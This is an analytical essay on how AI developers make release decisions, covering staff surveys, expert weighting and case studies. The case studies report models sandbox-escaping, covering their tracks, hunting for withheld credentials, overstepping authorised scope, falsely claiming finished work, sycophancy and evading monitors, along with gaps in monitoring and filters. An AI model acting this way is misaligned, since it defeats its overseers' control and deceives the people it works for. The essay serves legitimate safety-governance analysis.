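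The rule is the same in every row, but a clean result after a week is much weaker evidence than one after a month. With a 1% threshold for holding, reviewers could release after 16 clean days but not after seven. A reviewer who releases after seven days because testers found nothing has accepted more risk, perhaps without noticing. The chance of finding a fault probably falls as testing goes on, because testers find the easy ones first.

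Researchers could separate the three effects by giving hurried and unhurried reviewers the same file and asking each reviewer to estimate the probability of a serious fault and give a verdict. Less accurate estimates from the hurried group would indicate poorer reading. If hurried reviewers gave the same estimates but approved more often, they had lowered their standard for approval. A further group that chose its own tests would show how much evidence reviewers fail to gather when they are short of time.

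### How long AI developers allow for safety testing

In 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff felt pressured to rush GPT-4o's safety tests to meet its launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had far less time for testing than they had been given for earlier models. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

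That reply is partly right. A computer can run thousands of automated tests overnight, so a shorter review doesn't always produce less evidence. But automation helps less with work that depends on people, such as following up an odd result or inventing a new kind of attack. This work is also the most likely to find a fault that isn't on the checklist.

OpenAI has changed its procedures a good deal since the events in these accounts, but David Robinson also complained about the pace of launches after resigning from the company in 2026. The new outside assessors have more time, with Apollo Research's team working inside OpenAI for four months. But that period covers a programme of work and doesn't guarantee a minimum time with any particular model before its release. Anthropic, by contrast, allowed 24 hours for one of its reviews.

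These figures mean little unless we know how long the work needed. Green and colleagues compare the time a decision requires with the time available, and they see danger when it requires more than there is. A day might be enough to confirm that a small update hasn't changed a model's refusals, but far too short to assess a new capability in cyber offence. They also note that people can spend too long on simple decisions, which in a release review would take testers away from harder ones.

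Maintenance managers can often postpone a decision to get specialist advice, but Green and colleagues observe that they have to decide whether to postpone without that advice. A release reviewer asking for another week has the same difficulty, because they can't yet say what they would find. Such requests would be easier to judge if developers recorded how many days testers had with the final version of each model, which planned tests they didn't finish, and whether anyone was refused more time.

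## Polling staff and experts for a safety verdict

Extra testing time helps only while the tests can still show whether a model has a dangerous capability. A low score can help rule the capability out, but a high score is much less conclusive, because a model that does very well on short, tidy tasks might still be unable to do a job that takes weeks. Once a model passes nearly all of these tests, the developer needs other evidence, and Anthropic has turned to polling its own staff.

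### When the tests stop ruling anything out

Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Under its policy at the time, a model crossed an important threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. One test asked the model to speed up machine-learning code, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). It also scored about 0.61 on a suite of research tasks whose designer had set the rule-out limit at 0.6.

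Anthropic conceded in the model's *System Card* (2026) that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule out the model having reached the threshold. It called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

Reviewers already relied on expert opinion for some other dangers. More than a dozen specialists, including virologists, tested Opus 4.6 to see how much it would help someone develop a biological weapon, and then gave their views. The staff who judged its research ability instead drew on their experience of using it at work, partly with versions before the final one.

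### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether they thought there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This survey deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Anthropic recognised the drawback that people who use a model less have less informed opinions about it.

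| First answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months, with improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Several of the five who didn't answer "unlikely" had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. For example, someone might say that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

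Anthropic then reported the result as 0 out of 16 and based its finding mainly on the survey. It had set no cut-off beforehand, though it said it would expect a model past the threshold to get many positive answers across most areas of the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. As a precaution, Anthropic still wrote the report on the model's sabotage risk that its policy would have required if the model had crossed it.

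Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) later cited the survey as one of the main pieces of evidence for a much broader conclusion, that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

People do misread survey questions, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to check the odd answers, but it didn't check the 11 "unlikely" answers too. If one in five of those respondents had also misread the question, by imagining a harder job than Anthropic meant, a conversation would have moved about two of them towards "likely". Checking only one side can only lower the count of "likely" answers, whether or not the original count was too high.

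### METR's objections

METR examined the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies a serious problem with the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

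This is a serious problem when releasing an unsafe model would be harmful enough to justify holding back any model with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. Even if all 16 employees had immediately chosen the most reassuring answer, their average estimate could have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%, so no result of this survey could have justified a release by that standard.

METR also doubted that the staff were well calibrated. People are well calibrated if, for example, things they consider 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. METR especially doubted the staff's ability to judge how much a model they had barely used could improve with better scaffolding.

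The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title included "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for the next safety level, and staff read in bold at the top that the survey was a main input into ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR rated the wording a minor issue, along with the small sample and selective follow-up. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in conversation than on a form.

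Even a flawless survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing researchers entirely, for instance if it ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the direction.

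METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Its agreement is reassuring about Opus 4.6 but offers little support for using the survey to approve releases, because METR relied on evidence that appeared after the release and that a reviewer deciding beforehand could not have had.

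### The original and updated reviews

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April 2026. The original, which METR recommends, covers the risk report as METR received it. The updated version takes into account corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

The original version contains an objection that the updated version drops from its findings. One of the five employees never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR considered this a significant issue. It also noted that the report omitted the word "modest" from the survey's question about improvements to scaffolding, which made the result sound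 slightly stronger than it was.

METR's verdict and its other criticisms are the same in both versions. One answer out of 16 would hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk, but only someone with access to the private material could have spotted the mistake.

Under the conditions of that access, Anthropic could veto publication of the review, although the review was published without redactions. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive information but not block a review.

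### What Anthropic changed afterwards

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had already moved to a broader threshold, which was whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. But it still asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. According to Anthropic, one of 18 people thought the model was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding.

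This time Anthropic published the answers without following up with respondents. It suspected that the numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had before. That may be true, but the earlier fall came from questioning only the people who had given worrying answers.

The new result is more informative than "none of 16", though the published figures don't include the chances the other 13 people gave. If they all put it at zero, and the one convinced employee was certain, the average would still be 3/18, or about 17%. Anthropic called the results consistent with the model not being a drop-in researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos The System Card*, objects that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out that it was one, and he thinks they didn't. His question, like a safety case, puts the burden on the company to show that the model isn't a drop-in researcher.

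The survey mattered less to this verdict, because Anthropic relied mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, based on conversations with employees and observations of research at the company. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for that judgement, so it published examples of the model's failures. In one, an employee asked for a performance improvement, and the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

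Examples like these are useful because readers can judge whether a competent researcher would behave that way. They can't show how often the model fails, because Anthropic looked for failures and could presumably have found as many successes if it had looked for those instead.

After METR asked for more measures that might give early warning, Anthropic also began to track how quickly its models were improving. It combined the results of many benchmarks into one index and compared recent progress with an earlier period. The index showed Mythos Preview improving faster than the previous trend, but not how much of the improvement was due to AI doing research. Anthropic had to judge that itself, and it attributed the gains to other causes.

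In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still judged that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but it was less sure than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also saw signs that its models were speeding up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. An outside review would have been more valuable then than in February, because the judgement was closer.

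### How well people judge AI's effect on their own work

METR's doubts about calibration come partly from its own randomised trial, published in 2025, in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The developers expected the tools to make them faster and afterwards believed they had, but they took longer with AI.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR's later work suggests that newer tools do speed developers up, but by how much is uncertain. Many developers no longer want to work without AI, so those who take part, and the tasks they offer, may be unrepresentative. The trial's finding about self-report is less dated. Developers were wrong about whether AI had helped them, even though they had just done the work themselves.

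The developers overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their survey would have exaggerated the danger and made an unnecessary hold on the release more likely. The trial therefore shows that an experienced person's honest answer can be far from the truth, but not that the survey underestimated the risk.

Larger polls have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The staff may well be right that the model helps a great deal, but 130 self-assessments can't establish that it quadruples their output rather than doubling it.

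Even an accurate figure for individual productivity wouldn't be enough to resolve the safety question. Anthropic expects that doubling the pace of AI progress would take far more than doubling each person's productivity, partly because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

METR still uses surveys. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists one among its recent publications, along with observational evidence. Records of what people did can help check what they remember.

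### Ask for private numbers before discussion

METR suggested that Anthropic improve its survey by using a larger sample and neutral wording, including information about how long each person had used the model, and either offering an answer such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage. Letting people give any percentage seems better, because reviewers don't have to guess in advance which distinctions will matter.

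A developer can also check its forecasters later if they gave numerical probabilities. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score requires a specific probability, so it can't be calculated for an answer like "under 50%". Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 40% scores 0.16 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001.

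Anthropic's question had a three-month deadline, but to be a proper forecast it also needed a test that would settle the answer. Whether a model "could be made into" a researcher depends on scaffolding that perhaps nobody has tried to build. The company could instead have asked for the probability that, by a given date, the model would complete at least half of a fixed set of week-long research tasks without help.

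People should also write down their numbers before any meeting, as Kahneman suggests, to keep their errors as independent as possible.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much independence matters. If n people make errors of similar size, and the average correlation between any two people's errors is r, then for reducing random error their average is worth about as much as that of this many independent people:

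n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At a correlation of 0.3 between respondents, the 16 Anthropic employees polled would provide about as much information as 2.9 independent people, and a poll of 130 would provide only about as much as 3.3. Colleagues could easily be that correlated, since they use the same model, read the same internal messages and share the same hopes for the company. Beyond a small group, a developer probably gains more from asking different kinds of people, including some from outside the company, than from asking more of the same kind.

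The formula applies only to random errors. If everyone errs in the same direction, as the developers in METR's trial did, the average will be wrong in that direction too, however many people take part.

Discussion is still useful, because someone may know a fact that the others don't, or people may have understood the question differently. A sensible procedure would be for reviewers to submit a probability and their reasons privately, read everyone's reasons without names attached, discuss them, and then privately submit a second estimate. The organisers should check how everyone understood the question, including those who gave reassuring answers. If they keep both sets of estimates, they can later find out whether discussion tends to make them more accurate or only closer together.

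### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

A plain average gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis, devised a method that weights experts by their measured performance rather than by their seniority or confidence.

Each expert answers test questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. They should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the high one. These values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

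The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits those percentages. The analysts first calculate

D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a band, p is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four bands. An empty band adds nothing. D is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck, which analysts read from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

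Experts could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score that rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

In an invented example, three reviewers answer 20 test questions about earlier models, such as how many serious complaints users made in the first month. They then estimate the chance that a new model has a serious fault. For a perfectly calibrated reviewer, the four bands would contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers. The information scores are made up, and the cut-off for calibration is 0.05.

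| Reviewer | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Weight | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 59% | 20% |
| B | 2, 9, 7, 2 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 41% | 5% |
| C | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 0.0009 | 2.0 | 0% | 2% |

Reviewer C gave narrow ranges, but the true value fell outside nine of them, when about two misses would be expected. The plain average of the three estimates is 9%. Cooke's weights give 0.59 × 20% + 0.41 × 5%, or about 14%. With a 10% threshold for holding, the plain average would lead to release and the weighted average to a hold.

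Despite the gap in their weights, 20 questions give little reason to think A is a better judge than B, because a perfectly calibrated reviewer would do at least as badly as B more than half the time. The method is more reliable at identifying a poor judge like C. Weighting A and B equally and ignoring C would give a combined estimate of 12.5% and the same verdict.

Cooke and his colleagues have tested the method on many panels of professionals, in fields where answers to the test questions could be checked. Weighting experts by performance usually did better than weighting them equally. Critics pointed out that the early comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours the method. Later studies used some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the result. Performance weighting generally still did better, but by less. Much of this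 work comes from Cooke and his collaborators, so it deserves the same caution as any test of a tool by its designers.

The main difficulty for release reviews is finding suitable test questions. Skill at predicting user complaints may not carry over to judging whether a model could help build a weapon. Questions about the kind of evidence reviewers have to judge would be better, such as what an outside assessor will find when it repeats a test of cyber offence. Test questions can't show who is good at predicting disasters that have never happened, but they can identify reviewers who are often wrong when they say they are "almost certain".

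### Measuring how far reviewers disagree

A developer can also measure noise in its reviewers' judgements when it doesn't know the right answers. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Measuring it only requires several people to judge the same case separately, whereas measuring bias, a shared error in one direction, requires knowing the right answer.

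In one audit of this kind, executives at an insurance company wrote realistic descriptions of customers, and underwriters, who set premiums, each priced the same cases on their own. The researchers then compared pairs of underwriters, expressing the difference between their premiums as a percentage of the pair's average. The executives had expected modest differences, but the actual ones were several times larger, so what a customer paid depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file.

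Nobody at the company had noticed, because normally only one underwriter prices each customer. Similarly, in a release review one group examines each model and produces one verdict, so nobody sees what a different group would have decided.

In Anthropic's survey, estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised a person's productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. The survey wasn't a noise audit, because the respondents had different jobs and both extremes could have been accurate.

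A proper audit would give eight or ten reviewers the same complete file on a past or invented model. Each would separately write down the chance of a serious fault and a verdict. If one says 4% and another says 12%, they differ by 8 points, which is 100% of their average. With a threshold of 10%, the first would release the model and the second would hold it. If the reviewers gave similar probabilities but different verdicts, they would be disagreeing about how much harm to accept, and agreeing on a threshold in advance would help more than further testing.

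A fixed scoring rule would remove noise from how reviewers combine their ratings, but not from the ratings themselves. Low noise also doesn't prove accuracy, because reviewers who all trust the same misleading test will agree and still be wrong.

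## Six safety decisions examined afterwards

Accident investigators start from the outcome and work back to what the reviewers knew, whereas polls and noise audits record what reviewers think before the outcome is known. Two of the six decisions below come from aerospace, where outside investigators questioned the people involved. AI developers made the other four, and most of the evidence about those comes from the companies themselves.

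### Challenger: asking engineers to prove the danger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold, and that morning was much colder than any earlier launch day.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued in a conference call with NASA the evening before that the shuttle should not launch. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had examined the joints after the coldest previous launch and found black soot where gas had blown past a ring. He thought the cold had made the ring slower to seal. But gas had also got past a ring on a much warmer flight, so temperature couldn't be the whole explanation. When managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he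 couldn't. He later told the presidential commission on the accident that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness".

Thiokol first recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers criticised this sharply, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to discuss it privately. One executive told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the dispute.

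Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the Challenger launch was unsafe, when a pre-flight review normally required proof that it was safe. Suppose everyone on the call had agreed that the chance of disaster was 20%. That estimate would not prove the launch either safe or unsafe, so a manager who required proof of danger would launch, and one who required proof of safety would wait. Better data might have changed the estimate, but the burden of proof could decide the outcome on its own.

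Better use of the data might still have helped. Thiokol's charts concentrated on flights with damaged rings. The commission later plotted the undamaged flights too, and found that all the coldest launches had damage while most of the warmer ones had none. If a checklist had included an item on cases where nothing went wrong, someone might have drawn that chart. Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, criticised the engineers in 1997 for not drawing it. Boisjoly and several co-authors replied that Tufte had misunderstood which temperatures the engineers had that evening.

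A longer list of hazards probably wouldn't have helped, because the joint was already on NASA's list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the rings, then waived it for each later flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that nobody had knowingly gambled. Each shuttle that came home with damaged rings made the damage seem more normal, much as the typhoid physician's successes confirmed his hunches. The review already had the right experts, but they lacked the power to stop the launch, or at least a way to take their objection past the managers who had overruled them.

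### Nimrod: a safety case that assumed its conclusion

A Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe.

The Nimrod had a safety case before the loss. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done most of the work for a Ministry of Defence project team, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review of the loss, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and saved the aircraft. BAE had presented the work as finished when many hazards were still unresolved or unclassified, and neither the project team nor QinetiQ stopped it.

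Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. People who already believe an aircraft is safe will treat its safety case as paperwork. Warnings were scattered through maintenance records. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004, for example, and the fleet had a history of fuel leaks. Nobody put these facts together and asked whether leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe.

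A rule that no safety case is complete while any hazard remains open would have exposed the unfinished work. But a team in a hurry could have satisfied the rule by closing hazards without examining them, so the review would still have needed an expert. An engineer who knew both systems and traced the fuel lines and hot pipes through the aircraft would have had a good chance of seeing where they met.

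In principle, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to operate the system. The Challenger engineers lacked that arrangement. The Nimrod safety case had it, but was written backwards from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave wanted such documents to be renamed "risk cases", kept short, and written by people close to the aircraft.

### GPT-4o: good test results and uneasy testers

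OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI explained the decision on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

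The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately couldn't reveal a fault that came from combining them.

Before the launch, reviewers had three kinds of evidence about the finished update. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI also ran what it informally calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves. Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off, but none named sycophancy, and some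 were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI chose to launch because users had responded well, and has since called this the wrong decision. The A/B test deserved less weight than it got, because it was not independent of the training. If a developer trains a model partly to win users' approval and then measures whether users approve, a model that has learned to flatter will do well. Reviewers should therefore have expected about the same result from a sycophantic model as from a good one. The testers' unease was weak evidence, but they were judging something other than whether the model pleased them.

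A sycophancy test would have been the most useful addition to the checklist. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and OpenAI's written standards for its models discouraged the behaviour. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but nobody had made that work part of the launch process. Even without a test, adding the word "sycophancy" to the testers' form might have been enough. The testers knew what sycophancy was but weren't looking for it, and naming a fault seems to help most in that situation.

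OpenAI describes the choice as either launching the update or withholding it on subjective grounds. It could also have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what the testers had noticed. For example, staff could have collected the conversations that felt wrong, given the same prompts to the old version, and asked people who hadn't heard the concern to compare the answers. The delay would have done little harm, since the update didn't fix anything urgent.

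OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests, improve its other tests and experiments, and give more weight to spot checks by staff.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it directly.
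- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is its most far-reaching. At the time, it used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress, so a poor result did not directly block a launch. Outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI keeps the promise. They can verify that a sycophancy test now exists, but not how many testers must have concerns before OpenAI stops a release.

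### Claude Mythos Preview: a review in 24 hours

In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview before releasing it for internal use. With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff use a new version as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. This model was such a large improvement that Anthropic worried about what it might do inside the company's systems. For 24 hours, Anthropic limited the model to a small testing group and kept it out of the tools that let a model write and run code on its own.

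Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents. They checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capability, and security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights. They also ran an automated audit of its behaviour, including on a version they had altered to suppress its awareness of being tested. Research leaders then considered a single recommendation based on all the results.

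The team found no evidence that the model had coherent harmful goals, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or cryptographic keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor detecting them, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

Staff began using the model on 24 February, and the worst behaviour emerged only after that. A simulated user told one version to escape from a secured computer and contact a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites unasked. When a researcher asked another version to end one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. Other versions searched computer memory for credentials that staff had withheld, and a few tried to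 hide what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all from versions before the final one, and adjusted the training in response.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the review missed this. An automated auditor struggles to imitate a very long working session, and many of the worst behaviours are rare. A small testing group can't supply as wide a variety of tasks as a whole company. Having only a day encouraged people to look for blatant failures.

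Most short reviews would have missed these behaviours simply because they were so rare. Anthropic's monitoring later found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000. The table gives the chance of seeing each behaviour at least once, assuming rates of exactly one in 10,000 and one in 500,000 and test cases that resemble ordinary work.

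| Responses examined | Behaviour occurs once in 10,000 | Behaviour occurs once in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 18% |

Testers can improve these odds by creating situations designed to elicit misbehavior, provided they think of the right ones. Testing for a week instead of a day would also have helped, but the same small group would still have tried only the tasks it could think of.

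A checklist could have fixed one of the weaknesses. Anthropic concluded afterwards that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier version, so that technical problems didn't use up the 24 hours. An expert might have learned more from the training records. Monitoring during training had revealed loosely similar behaviour, which raised some concern, but staff couldn't tell how it would carry over to real use. In about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got round network restrictions and reached the internet, using the same technique as in the later escape. A reviewer who noticed this might have spent most of the day testing long sessions with network access. But the same records contained many other oddities, from switching languages to retrying a failed action hundreds of times, and the reviewer would have had to pick out the one that mattered.

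Anthropic still thinks the review was worth doing and plans to repeat it. That seems right, since it would have been very useful to learn within a day that a model was willing to steal its own weights on request. But a clean result isn't enough to clear the model for unsupervised work.

Monitoring caught what the review missed, but it also had gaps. Anthropic admits in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while it was developing the model. It considered these processes tolerable for this model but too lax for more capable ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. By August, one monitor covered every response with extended reasoning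 from common agent tools, but another sampled only 0.2% of the remaining internal traffic that involved tool use. In one incident, unmonitored agents deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were missing.

### Eleven months without biological filters

In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with filters that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 those filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. The company disclosed this in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the unfiltered models. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had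 vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out someone trying to make a known type of weapon.

This was an omission, since Anthropic knew the filters had to run. A setting meant only for internal use had switched them off for this traffic. The same setting stopped the system from recording requests that the filters would have flagged, so reviewers received no warnings for eleven months and could not tell from this whether any misuse had occurred.

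If anyone had been counting alerts, the lack of them could have served as a warning. Even a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless exchange in a million would have produced about 133 false alarms over that period. A weekly count of alerts from each source of traffic would have shown zero for one of the largest sources, which might have led someone to ask why.

A checklist item could have caught the problem sooner by requiring staff to send a known harmful request through every route to the model, then confirm that the filter blocked it and the log recorded it. The test needs no expertise in biology, takes a few minutes, and produces a log entry, so nobody can complete the item from memory. Software could run it daily. But the test works only if the list of routes is complete. Anthropic says its first Risk Report, in February 2026, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of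 risk, so a reviewer who took the routes from that report would have missed the platforms. Compiling the list from records of where traffic comes from would be safer.

The gap also undermined the company's risk ratings. In February Anthropic called the risk very low. In the Mythos Preview system card in April, it again judged its safeguards sufficient to keep the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon very low, though not negligible. In August it revised the February rating to low. In the earlier assessments, the experts may have reasoned well about what the models could do, but they relied on a safeguard that wasn't running on much of the traffic.

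After finding the gap, Anthropic had a model search everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 others. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. The Next Web reports that they found a handful of conversations that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

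This is fairly reassuring about the 62. It is less reassuring about the 378 red-teaming transcripts, because Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got in by being hired as a red-teamer. If five of the 378 had been real attempts by such an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. Staff might also have struggled to recognise a real attempt, since a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous things.

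Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and, in its view, useful help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the general argument because someone stuck on one or two particular problems might need only one good answer. He shares Anthropic's main worry that there may be other gaps like this one. He also points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review prompted by OpenAI's troubles.

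Anthropic fixed problems much faster than it found them. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that contractors had obtained a key giving them access to several models, including Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes, but the key had been usable for several weeks.

In the same Risk Report, Anthropic used judgement to overrule a formal argument. It wrote that its case on misalignment probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it raised the rating to "low". According to ai.rud.is, the main reason was a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which models had their usual safeguards removed and were deliberately given internet access. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, models took action against real targets. Senior staff disagreed about raising the rating, according to a review of the report that Anthropic commissioned from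 its own model, Mythos 5. Mowshowitz supports the higher rating because the argument itself might be wrong. The override is easier to defend because it errs towards caution, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed the evaluation transcripts when it published the report.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but shelved it in September. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorised, and it reported its own actions poorly. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September.

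The warning here was a set of test results. With GPT-4o, managers had to weigh good scores against a few people's unease, and they went with the scores. This time somebody had already listed the faults and found a way to measure them, which makes a warning harder to dismiss. The decision fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to let deception and unreliability block a launch, but it also came soon after the Hugging Face break-in and September's pause in training. Reviewers might have approved the same scores a year earlier. If so, they may have learned from experience since then, or recent bad publicity may have made them more cautious, as elections seem to make judges.

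Exceeding authorised scope and failing to report it are worse together than either is alone. Suppose a model exceeds its scope in 1% of tasks. If it reports 90% of these breaches, its user is unaware of a breach in 0.1% of tasks, but if it reports only half, that rises to 0.5%. A scoring rule that averaged separate ratings for scope and honesty would not capture this, because the rate of unreported breaches is the breach rate multiplied by the share that go unreported. A person reading both results would probably notice the problem, and a rule that set a minimum for each rating would probably flag it too.

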